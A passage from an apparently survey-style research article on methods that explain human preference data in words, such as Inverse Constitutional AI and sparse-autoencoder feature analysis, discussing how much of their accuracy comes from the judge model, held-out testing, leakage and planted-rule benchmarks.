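| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| is more concise and structured | 42.7% (94.6%) | 42.9% (95.5%) | 47.4% (98.6%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 49.1% (31.2%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
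| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |
| is overly general and vague | 26.1% (23.1%) | 26.8% (9.6%) | 30.4% (15.7%) |

The rule about numbered lists is highly accurate on PRISM, but its accuracy overstates its influence on the annotators because it applies to fewer than one pair in five. By the formula for ranking rules, it gains about 8 labels per 100 pairs, while the rule about lengthy responses gains about 15. The bias toward length is a real pattern in the data, but it leaves most of the choices unexplained. Someone who used only the length rule and guessed on the remaining pairs would reproduce just 57% of PRISM's labels.

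These figures are more reliable than those for individual users because almost all of them are based on hundreds or thousands of pairs, though the AlpacaEval figure for neutrality is based on about 14. They are still consistent with several explanations of what annotators wanted. The rule about lengthy responses is worded in a derogatory way that few annotators would accept as their reason, and its score would be the same if they had wanted detail. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that annotators who preferred definitive stances may have been reacting against chatbots that hedge too much, rather than looking for a lack of nuance.

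Some patterns also depend on the dataset. Neutral responses do better than chance in PRISM but worse in Chatbot Arena. Researchers asked PRISM's participants to discuss contentious subjects, while Chatbot Arena's visitors ask whatever they like, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the people.

### Reversed labels

To test whether the method could extract preferences opposite to the judge's own, Findeis and colleagues reversed every AlpacaEval preference label. Without a constitution, the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. With constitutions extracted from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 new reversed pairs. When they repeated the experiment with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, the constitutions raised agreement from 34% to 61%.

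Under the best of these constitutions, the judge should select responses that use simpler, less engaging language, contain "incorrect or nonsensical logic" and lack detailed achievements. Under another, the judge should select responses that end abruptly. The annotators had chosen the other response in every pair, and the experimenters reversed the labels without regard to the responses' content. Both constitutions are therefore certainly wrong as accounts of anyone's reasons for choosing a response.

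The same principles may still be faithful at the level of features. Suppose that someone corrects the nonsensical logic in a response and changes nothing else. The annotators would probably choose the response more often, so the reversed labels would mark it as rejected more often. The principle "Select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic" would therefore correctly identify a feature that affects the reversed labels and the direction of its effect, even though the annotators never wanted nonsense.

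This case is artificial, but an ordinary mistake could produce it. If someone swapped the columns for chosen and rejected responses in a real dataset, the method would return a constitution that favours bad answers, and that constitution would pass a test on held-out data. An analyst who read it as a description of the annotators would conclude that they were perverse or malicious.

The score does not establish feature-level faithfulness either, because the judge can do well without using most of the principles. Findeis and colleagues inverted GPT-4o's ordinary choices and found that these matched 72% of the reversed labels, more than the constitutions did. A judge can therefore reproduce most of these labels by picking the answer it would normally reject. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles opposed to the judge's usual preferences may be enough to bring out an "opposite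 persona" that rejects good answers even on pairs the principles do not cover. Consistent with this, agreement rose from 66% to 70% when they stopped removing duplicate principles, perhaps because repetition strengthened the message. If they are right, a constitution that mentions nonsense could score well on pairs in which neither response contains any.

At least one principle in the best constitution for the reversed labels seems to contribute little. It favours responses that maintain "consistency in classification", while the best constitution for the original labels favours "consistent category naming". If these mean the same thing, they cannot both be right, because the two datasets have opposite labels. Both constitutions scored well overall, but those scores do not show which of the five principles were responsible.

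When Findeis and colleagues replaced the testing and filtering steps with a random draw from the clustered candidates, agreement with the reversed labels fell to 41%. Agreement also depended on the judge. With the same constitutions, GPT-4o reached 66% and GPT-3.5-Turbo only 39%.

### Measuring how responses differ

Inverse Constitutional AI can only test rules that a language model generates from a labelled pair. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, first finds how the responses in a dataset differ, without using the labels, and then checks which differences correlate with people's choices.

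An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The method subtracts one response's numbers from the other's, which describes how the two differ but in a form that people cannot read. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, then re-expresses this difference using 32 features, of which about four are nonzero for a typical pair. Using so few at a time encourages each feature to represent one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of it and negative if the second does.

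The features are only numbers, so a language model looks at five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different examples. To check the descriptions, another model reads 300 held-out pairs and marks which response fits each description better, or that neither does. Movva and colleagues calculate the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values, and keep the description with the highest correlation. They call this correlation "fidelity". It measures how well a sentence describes a feature and doesn't use the annotators' choices.

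Movva and colleagues then drop any feature whose best description has no statistically significant correlation with it. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset pass. The threshold is fairly low, since with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, even after correcting for testing 32 features. The average correlation is 0.33, so a typical description accounts for roughly a ninth of the variation in its feature. This is partly because the checking model can give only three answers, while the feature varies continuously. They advise treating the descriptions as a starting point and looking at the underlying examples.

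The labels come in at the last step, which estimates how each feature relates to the annotators' choices:

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma\big(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big)$$

Here $y=1$ means that the annotator chose the first response, $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The coefficient $\beta_j$ describes how strongly feature $j$ predicts the choice between responses of the same length. Without the length term, features that mostly reflect length appear among the strongest predictors. The equation controls for length, which a computer can measure exactly, but it includes only one other feature at a time. If structured answers also tend to be more accurate, the coefficient for structure will partly reflect accuracy.

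### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues tested how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture by predicting the labels from all the features at once. They compared these predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same kind of data. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the annotator chose the first response than to a random pair in which the annotator chose the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766.

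| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The features capture about two thirds of what the reward model can predict, even though an average of only four are active per pair. They do almost as well as the reward model on Chatbot Arena, but much worse on HH-RLHF, a collection of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. This is possibly because the features describe only the responses, while the right response depends on the request. For example, people may welcome a refusal to help with a crime but not a refusal to give a recipe. When Movva and colleagues let a predictor based on the full embeddings account for how request and response combine,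 its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

These scores measure how well the numerical features predict choices, so a feature can score well even if the sentence describing it fits only loosely. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the score at least tests the wording, because a judge has to apply the written principle.

Movva and colleagues state that the features they describe correlate with annotators' choices, but that they cannot be sure whether the features causally affect human preference. In Community Alignment, for example, they find that responses emphasising environmental sustainability win 34 percentage points less often than comparable responses without it. Since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, this does not necessarily mean that they were indifferent to the environment.

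The examples suggest another explanation. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response opened by saying that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices. The dataset's creators had asked a single model for four responses with "diverse values", which could explain why environmental advice appeared where nobody had asked for it. Movva and colleagues conclude that people rejected these responses because the topic was irrelevant. If so, the feature does influence choices on these prompts, and removing the remarks about sustainability might well have changed some of those choices. But a developer who concluded that the annotators generally dislike environmentalism would still be wrong about their reasons, and about which responses they would choose if they asked how to reduce their emissions.

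The method can be useful even when it doesn't show why people chose as they did. On Chatbot Arena, the strongest feature was a dislike of refusals, and in most of the pairs with the highest values, people chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities did not suffer. This is good evidence about what the reward model learned from those pairs. Swapping the labels works whether users chose the unsafe answers because they enjoyed the content, wanted to test the models or wanted their request fulfilled.

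Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length and the method's other features, 43 of their 50 features were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena and tended to find broad principles, such as answering the question directly. When they put both sets of features into the same analysis, each still contributed significant predictors, so the two methods partly find different things. Because the comparison counts predictors, a method could score higher by finding more proxy features.

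### Predictive hypotheses about other texts

Researchers use the same kind of test outside preference data. In hypothesis generation, a language model reads texts with known outcomes, such as headlines and their click rates, and proposes what distinguishes the successful ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, defines the task as finding natural-language concepts that predict a target variable.

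In HypoGeniC, an early method from 2024, a language model proposes hypotheses from a few examples, and the method tracks how accurately each one predicts the outcomes of further examples. When the hypotheses fail on enough examples, the model writes new ones based on those failures. For telling genuine reviews from deceptive ones, classification with the resulting hypotheses beat prompting a model with a few labelled examples by 13.9%. Prediction may be enough for this task. If fake reviews tend to contain more superlatives, a website can use that to find them, whether or not the writers use them deliberately.

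*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, the forerunner of *What's In My Human Feedback?* The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the texts, selects the features that best predict the outcome and has a language model describe them. On real datasets, including speeches in the US Congress and online headlines, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods. A typical hypothesis would be that headlines that mention surprise get more clicks. An editor who reads this will probably want to mention surprise in the next headline, but that would help only if the mention itself attracts readers. Such headlines may get more clicks only because they tend to accompany more interesting stories.

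*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a later version that lets researchers name other variables to account for. Its selection step now picks features that predict the outcome among texts of the same kind, for example within one policy area or period. This can reveal patterns that point in opposite directions in different groups and cancel out in the full dataset. It also removes some false explanations, but only those that involve a variable the researcher named.

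### Later versions of Inverse Constitutional AI

Most changes to Inverse Constitutional AI are meant to produce better candidate principles. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, noticed that many of the method's principles were too specific, such as one that favoured responses engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They rewrote the prompt to ask for more general principles, and chose the principle nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. In a second version, they also grouped pairs whose responses differed in similar ways and asked for one principle that covered three of those pairs.

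Henneking and Beger tested the constitutions on 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets. On UltraFeedback, they kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 71.2% with the original method to 73.8% and 76.2% with the two new versions. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which they did not filter, the three scores were 60.7%, 60.6% and 60.8%. They explain that the responses in this dataset differ so subtly that even people struggle to guess the labels. When they gave the judge a constitution about irrelevant matters, such as preferring cats to dogs, it scored 56.6% on this unfiltered data, about four points lower than with the extracted principles.

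Clifford and colleagues describe a version that revises principles after testing them. A language model receives pairs that a principle predicted incorrectly and pairs that it predicted correctly, then adds conditions or exceptions to fix the errors while keeping the correct predictions. "Choose the more concise response" might become "choose the more concise response unless the user asks for a story". This could bring a principle closer to what the annotators did. But it could also make a principle based on a proxy feature fit the annotations by adding enough exceptions, just as someone could rescue the alphabetical rule for choosing universities by listing the cases where it fails.

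In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) try to capture more of the considerations behind each choice. Instead of asking a model once why the annotator preferred a response, they have it simulate a debate between several personas who offer competing rationales, and derive principles from these rationales. On two collections of preferences about creative work, these principles predicted choices better on average than those of earlier methods, and AI judges preferred the constitutions. Kingslin and colleagues describe the result as a more faithful preference structure. However, the personas are invented, and their rationales do not come from the annotators. Debate can widen the range of candidate reasons, which helps if the original method missed the true one. But better prediction does not show that the debate found the true reason, and the AI judges' approval is evidence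 only that the constitutions are plausible.

People's approval may not differ much between the methods either. Bell and colleagues, who extend Inverse Constitutional AI with principles grounded in people's stated reasons, asked participants to rate individual principles from both methods. They found no statistically significant difference in ratings on six of seven qualities, and no statistically significant preference for either method's principles.

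### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Testing on new pairs protects against overfitting, which is a serious danger when a method tries many rules on few labels. Consider a Chatbot Arena user with nine judgements. A rule unrelated to the user's preferences, with a 50% chance of matching each label, will match at least eight of the nine about 2% of the time. If a method tries 100 independent rules of this kind, the chance that at least one matches eight or more labels is about 86%. The filter will keep that rule because it scores at least 89%, but the rule would be right only about half the time on new judgements by the same user.

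The constitutions for the reversed AlpacaEval labels passed this kind of test. On average they matched about 43 of the 65 held-out labels, and a single constitution unrelated to the labels would match that many less than 1% of the time. Although the principles described reasons that nobody had, together with the judge they captured something true of the whole dataset, not just of the pairs used to extract them.

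Held-out pairs cannot expose this kind of error, because researchers usually obtain them by splitting one dataset at random. The same chatbots wrote the responses in both parts, and the same population of annotators judged them. Length and thoroughness are therefore about as correlated in the test pairs as in the extraction pairs, so a rule about length works equally well on both.

Testing principles on a different dataset is more demanding, since the features may occur in other combinations there. Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same features in five datasets and found that several were favored in some datasets and disfavored in others. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. A principle about jokes extracted from the Reddit data would therefore fail on HH-RLHF, but the failure would not prove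 it wrong about Reddit, whose users may enjoy jokes more than paid annotators do.

A principle that does better than chance on every dataset can still name a proxy feature. The rule favouring overly lengthy responses did better than chance on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. But chatbots wrote the answers in all three, and their longer answers usually contain more information.

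## How much of the score comes from the judge

Developers train language models on human judgements much like those in these datasets, so a judge asked to pick the better response without a constitution will often pick the one people chose. A judge that reproduces 65% of the labels with a constitution might therefore have reproduced most of those labels without one.

On ordinary AlpacaEval labels, a constitution lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators by about four points and raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 2.6. Findeis and colleagues also tested a judge that sees no labels and makes up its own principles for each pair, using a method adapted from PopAlign. GPT-4o reached 69.1% this way and GPT-3.5-Turbo 67.2%, both within a point of their scores with constitutions extracted from 65 labelled pairs. The annotators' choices that went into those constitutions therefore added nothing measurable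 to the score.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked the same medical answers twice, once with five written criteria and once on overall quality alone. The two sets of rankings agreed on which answer was better in 91.5% of pairs.

Giving a judge explicit criteria can still help. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges' scores correlated less closely with human judgements after the researchers removed the evaluation criteria. But a judge may not follow a criterion that conflicts with its biases. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that judges given an explicit criterion were consistently less accurate when it conflicted with the majority's preference, and suggests that training had biased the models toward majority preferences.

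Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the medical answer unchanged. They expected the judge's pass or fail verdict to reverse too, but it reversed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". The judge was a small model, and stronger ones may do better. But if a principle doesn't affect the judge's verdicts, the score will be the same whether or not the principle describes the annotators correctly.

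### Why a list is not yet a decision rule

Suppose a constitution's three principles are to choose the more accurate response, the more concise one, and the friendlier one. A user asks how to get blood out of a shirt. Response A is accurate but long and curt. Response B is short and friendly but recommends hot water, which sets the stain. One principle favours A and two favour B, and the constitution has no rule for resolving the conflict. A majority vote would pick B, but a rule that puts accuracy first would pick A.

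Even this short list is compatible with eight decision rules. When all three principles agree, the choice is clear. In each of the three remaining cases, one principle opposes the other two, and a rule can follow either side, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 possibilities. A judge given the list has to settle these cases, but its answers do not show how it does so.

Clifford and colleagues therefore divide the work into three roles. A discoverer reads labelled pairs and proposes principles. A language model called the annotator votes for A, B or "not applicable" on each pair under each principle. An executor then makes the final choice. It can be a judge that reads the whole constitution, or a fixed rule that anyone can check, such as a majority vote or a priority vote. A priority vote follows the applicable principle with the best record on the training pairs. They also trained decision trees, which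 check one vote at a time, and LightGBM, which combines many small trees.

They tested six language models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Each constitution had 30 principles, selected to make the majority vote as accurate as possible on the training pairs. The table gives average reconstruction accuracy over the 18 combinations of model and dataset, with margins of error of about two to three points. The last column uses principles from ICAI+, their refined version of Inverse Constitutional AI.

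| Executor | Original principles, training pairs | Original principles, held-out pairs | ICAI+ principles, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 66.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote picked the same response on 73.4% of held-out pairs. Combined with the accuracy of each, this implies that both were right on about 49% of pairs, only the judge on 15%, only the majority vote on 11%, and neither on 24%. Nearly a quarter of the judge's correct answers therefore came on pairs that the majority vote got wrong. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's "implicit policy" and not from the constitution.

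The drop from training pairs to held-out pairs suggests the same. The majority vote lost almost nine points, while the judge lost only two. The majority vote was bound to lose more because the researchers had selected the principles to suit it, but a judge that relied heavily on those principles would probably have lost more than two points.

In one combination, DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, at least half of the 30 principles applied to none of the 128 held-out pairs, and only about two applied to an average pair. The judge still matched 68% of the labels, against 62% for the majority vote. Its instructions were to choose the response that was "better overall" based on the principles, which left room for its own opinion. Findeis and colleagues instead told their judge to choose at random when no rule applied. The judge's prompt also had a separate place for the user's question, which the prompt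 for the votes lacked, so the judge may sometimes have had more information.

The single trees did worst, and Clifford and colleagues prove a result that may explain why. Suppose that an odd number $d$ of principles all vote and a tree has to reproduce the majority. Before it can answer A, it must have seen at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for A, because otherwise the unseen votes could all go to B. At most $(d-1)/2$ votes then remain unseen, so each endpoint of the tree covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ patterns of votes. Since $2^{d-1}$ patterns have a majority for A, the tree needs at least

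$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{2^{(d-1)/2}}=2^{(d-1)/2}$$

endpoints. For 29 principles, that is 16,384. A tree small enough for a person to read has to rely on a few principles and ignore the rest.

### The same principle in different models

A fixed voting rule removes the judge from the last step, but a language model still casts the votes. When two different models both considered one of the original principles applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time on average. The figure was 73.0% with ICAI+ principles, though the paper's introduction gives that number for the original principles. Agreement ranged from about 65% to 80% across pairs of models, compared with 50% for random votes.

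When one model voted twice on the same principles, its votes agreed only 80.5% of the time, even though Clifford and colleagues had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. Agreement between different models was about eight points lower. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement between models to real differences in interpretation. The eight-point gap supports this, but most of the disagreement occurs even when a single model votes twice.

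Different models also discover different principles. On PRISM, DeepSeek's constitution scored 65.7% and GPT-4o-mini's 66.0%, each with its own model as the judge. DeepSeek's principles favour responses that express understanding of the user's concern or that fully embody a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's favour more detailed cleaning steps and practical advice about cash flow. The two lists may be competing explanations of the same choices. But the scores may also be similar because neither judge relied much on its list. Simply counting the votes gave only 60.8% for GPT-4o-mini's constitution, compared with 65.2% for DeepSeek's.

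ICAI+ is meant to make principles less dependent on the model that applies them. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled pairs and discards those that rarely apply or that match too few labels, usually less than 55%. It rewrites principles with middling accuracy, using examples of their successes and failures. Adding this rewriting step made the majority vote more accurate than discarding alone did. With the resulting principles, the majority vote was nearly as accurate as the judge, and the two agreed on 78.4% of pairs.

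Clifford and colleagues take this as a sign that the refined principles leave less for the judge to fill in. The wording of some principles suggests another explanation. One AlpacaEval constitution begins by favouring the response with "the most correct and complete essential information". A model that votes on this principle is almost deciding which response is better overall. Under the voting instructions, it must also apply "general quality criteria" and, when uncertain, choose the response that fits better overall. If many principles draw out the model's overall preference, counting the votes will give much the same answers as asking the judge directly, even if the constitution has captured nothing specific about the annotators.

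A run without principles could help distinguish between these explanations, but Clifford and colleagues do not report one. Their judge's score varied little between constitutions: 64.5% with the original principles, 65.5% with the refined ones, and 64.1% with original principles selected by individual performance, a method that tended to produce more repetitive lists.

### Explanations that give away the answer

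Researchers studying explanations of AI models encountered a related problem several years earlier. One way to evaluate an explanation is to test whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer, a property called simulatability. But the observer may succeed only because the explanation restates the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The model answers "exhaustion" and explains that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. Anyone could pick the answer from this explanation without learning how the model reached it.

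Their measure makes two corrections. Let $x_i$ be the question, $\hat e_i$ the explanation and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. The expression $\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]$ is 1 if the observer predicts the answer correctly from the question and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The measure subtracts the observer's success with the question alone. It also separates explanations from which the observer can guess the answer without the question ($k=1$, leaking) from the rest ($k=0$), and gives the two groups equal weight:

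$$\text{LAS}=\frac12\sum_{k\in\{0,1\}}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Big)$$

These corrections changed the ranking of explanations. On commonsense questions, one system's explanations let the observer, a small language model, predict 92.3% of the system's answers, while the figure for explanations written by people was 90.1%. After adjustment, the people's explanations scored 14.7 points and the system's scored −1.3. Even good explanations often leaked the answer. By the observer's estimate, the people's explanations did so about 85% of the time on these questions and 97% of the time on a second task.

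The first correction also applies directly to constitutions, with the pair in place of the question and the judge as the observer. The contribution of the principles is the judge's accuracy with them minus its accuracy without them. For GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, this difference is about −4 points.

The second correction matters less here, because one constitution serves every pair. If researchers shuffle the order of the responses, someone who sees only the principles cannot tell whether the annotator chose A or B. But a very specific principle can still reveal a label. The rule about the word "plagiarism", which came from a user with only 12 judgements, probably identified the chosen response in one conversation. Hase and colleagues' check would miss this, because the judge needs to read the responses to use the hint. Testing on held-out pairs removes most of this leakage, since the conversation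 that produced the rule is not in the test.

A judge's prior knowledge is the greater difficulty, and it also affects newer work on simulatability. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models, as observers, to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so an observer who always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Observers without explanations or examples scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores little. For a task about professions, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both led to the same average score of 0.712. The observers had at most 15 billion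 parameters, so larger models might use explanations better.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more cases where the classifier is wrong, because general knowledge helps less there. Researchers could also report a constitution's accuracy separately for pairs where the unaided judge disagrees with the annotators, which are the only pairs where a constitution can correct the judge. A constitution that simply reversed the judge's choices would do well on these pairs and badly on the rest, so accuracy on the rest matters too.

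### Deleting a principle

A natural way to test a single principle is to delete it, run the judge again and see whether the score falls. This resembles an intervention test, but it intervenes on the judge. Let $c_i(C)$ be the judge's choice on pair $i$ with constitution $C$, and $C\setminus P$ the same constitution without principle $P$. Deleting $P$ lowers the score by

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb 1[c_i(C)=y_i]-\mathbb 1[c_i(C\setminus P)=y_i]\Big)$$

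The annotators' labels $y_i$ are the same in both terms. The annotators made their choices before anyone wrote the principle, so deleting it cannot show what they would have chosen if the responses had been different.

In the earlier example, annotators always chose the more thorough response, and a judge with both rules scored highest, at 80%, by always following length. Deleting the length rule lowers the score to 75%, because the judge falls back on its imperfect estimates of thoroughness, while deleting the thoroughness rule leaves the score at 80%. By this test, length, which is only a proxy, contributes five points, and thoroughness, the true reason, contributes none. Swapping one principle for another has the same limitation, because it also changes only the judge's choices.

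The result may not even measure what the principle contributes to the judge. If the constitution contains two versions of a principle, deleting one may change nothing. Deleting a principle can also alter how the judge applies the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts when it reads criteria one at a time with its verdicts when it reads up to ten together. With Qwen3-32B, about 11% of the verdicts on medical conversations changed, and only 36% of the conversations kept the same verdict on every criterion. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation cannot explain the difference.

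A majority vote avoids this problem if the votes are already recorded, because removing one principle's votes doesn't change the others. Clifford and colleagues did something similar when they varied the number of principles. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy fell once constitutions grew beyond 20 to 30 principles, because weak principles began to outvote better ones. But the model had voted on several principles in one prompt, so each vote may have depended on which other principles were in that prompt.

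### Controls for the judge's contribution

Several comparisons can show how much the principles add. Researchers have run most of them, though on different datasets.

| Control | What it tests | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| No principles | Whether the judge needs a constitution | Findeis and colleagues, on all their datasets |
| Principles written without labels | Whether the annotators' choices contributed | Findeis and colleagues, on AlpacaEval |
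| Irrelevant principles | Whether the content of the principles matters | Henneking and Beger, on two datasets |
| Another person's or group's principles | Whether the principles are specific to these annotators | Findeis and colleagues, on Chatbot Arena and PRISM |
| Fixed voting rule | Whether the judge adds its own way of weighing principles | Clifford and colleagues, on three datasets |
| Second judge | Whether the result depends on one model | Findeis and colleagues, on reversed AlpacaEval labels |

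The judge did surprisingly well with irrelevant principles. With Henneking and Beger's constitution about topics such as cats and dogs, its advantage over chance on harmlessness judgements was roughly three fifths as large as with extracted principles.

Swapping constitutions between groups had a larger effect. On the PRISM pairs from the group that favoured Mistral-7b, the group's own constitutions raised GPT-4o's agreement by 19 points, while the other group's constitutions lowered it by eight, to 50.0%. The principles' content clearly changed the judge's choices. But each group's own constitutions had an advantage because they were tested on the pairs used to produce them, and the prompt in this experiment instructed the judge not to follow its own opinion.

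A second judge gives some protection against the quirks of one model. Findeis and colleagues gave two Claude models a constitution that GPT-4o had written for reversed labels. The Claude models matched 59% and 60% of those labels, up from 24% and 37% without the constitution, while GPT-4o matched 70% with it. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence when the principles match preferences the judges share. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying criteria without using human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

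None of these studies ran all the controls on the same held-out human labels. Running them all would show how much a constitution adds to the judge's accuracy, but a principle that is only a proxy for the annotators' reasons could still pass every control. In the length example, "choose the longer response" would beat an irrelevant principle, work under a fixed voting rule and give the same 80% with any judge that can measure length, even though the annotators never cared about length.

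## Experiments in which the true rule is known

If experimenters write the labelling rule themselves, they know the correct explanation and can check whether a method finds it. In the length example, "choose the longer response" would then count as wrong despite its score of 80%. Experimenters can also use the same data to measure both how many labels an explanation reproduces and how much of the true rule it recovers.

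### Three rules in thirty pairs

Findeis and colleagues first tried Inverse Constitutional AI on three small datasets of this kind. Each has 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. In one dataset, the rules favour cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry, choices on which neither people nor language models have a general preference. Another uses rules that a language model would follow anyway, favouring truthful, helpful and polite answers over false, useless and rude ones. The third reverses those labels, so the false, useless or rude answer is preferred.

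Findeis and colleagues ran the method six times on each dataset with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The extracted constitutions raised the judge's agreement with the labels on the cats-and-colours and reversed datasets. On the dataset with conventional rules, agreement stayed high but varied more. The researchers assessed recovery by reading the constitutions and concluded that these "often closely correspond" to the planted rules. They do not report how many rules each run recovered.

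A count would have been useful, because a high score on these datasets doesn't require all three rules. If each rule applies only to its own ten pairs, a judge that knows two of them and guesses on the other pairs will match 25 of the 30 labels on average, or 83%. On the reversed dataset, the single principle "Choose the worse response" could reproduce every label without naming any of the three qualities, because it covers false, useless and rude answers.

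The test shows that the method can find simple rules in very little data, including rules that run against the model's training. But these datasets offer few wrong explanations to choose from. If one response is about cats and the other about dogs, the animal is probably the most obvious difference between them.

### Relabelling real conversations

Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT thesis also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, planted rules in more realistic data. Kostolansky took 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, split evenly between its helpfulness and harmlessness parts, and had a language model relabel them. The model was to pick the less harmful response in 5,000 pairs and the more helpful one in the other 5,000.

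Kostolansky's method clusters the pairs by their embeddings, and a language model then reads ten pairs from each cluster and states the rule behind them. This can work only if pairs labelled by the same rule end up in the same cluster, and they did not. Whether Kostolansky asked for two clusters or 20, nearly every cluster contained roughly equal numbers of pairs labelled by each rule. Kostolansky concludes that the clusters followed the topics of the conversations instead of the preferences.

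The relabelling was also partly to blame. On some pairs the assigned rule could not separate the responses, as when the model had to pick the less harmful of two harmless answers. On other pairs both rules favoured the same response. Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn, and one response gives sound advice while the other is rude and useless. Both rules favour the sound advice, so the label cannot show which one the model applied. Kostolansky points out that two people with different principles can likewise agree on a label. A fairer test would have used only pairs on which the two rules disagree. An explanation also doesn't need to sort the pairs by rule, since a constitution could name both rules without identifying which one decided each pair.

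The thesis gives predictive scores only for the original human labels on the harmlessness data. The principles matched between 51.7% and 68.3% of these labels on average, depending on the settings. The best cluster reached 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 pairs on which Kostolansky tested each cluster. If the principles of all ten clusters in a run were right 67% of the time, which was the average in that run, at least one cluster would do this well about a third of the time. When Kostolansky knew the rules, the clusters did not separate them at all, though someone who saw only these scores might think that the method had found some of the annotators' principles.

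### Recovery and prediction in HypoBench

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of methods that explain outcomes in words. Its 194 datasets cover seven real tasks, such as spotting deceptive reviews, where nobody knows the true hypotheses, and five synthetic tasks with planted rules.

In one synthetic task, a method has to work out which features of people's tweets predict how they vote. A language model writes tweet templates with gaps, along with phrases to fill them, such as "supports immigration reform" or "champions gun rights". The researchers generate every combination of template and phrases. A formula with random weights assigns each tweet to a Democratic voter, a Republican voter or someone who will vote for a third party or abstain. Because the weights are random, championing gun rights may count towards a Democratic vote. In another task, a decision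 tree admits or rejects college applicants based on grades, publications and similar facts.

Liu and colleagues measure recovery with a hypothesis discovery rate. Let $Z$ be the set of features in the true rule and $\hat Z$ the set of features in the generated hypotheses. $\text{RC}$, or relationship correctness, is the average mark from 0 to 1 for how accurately the hypotheses describe the effects of the true features they found:

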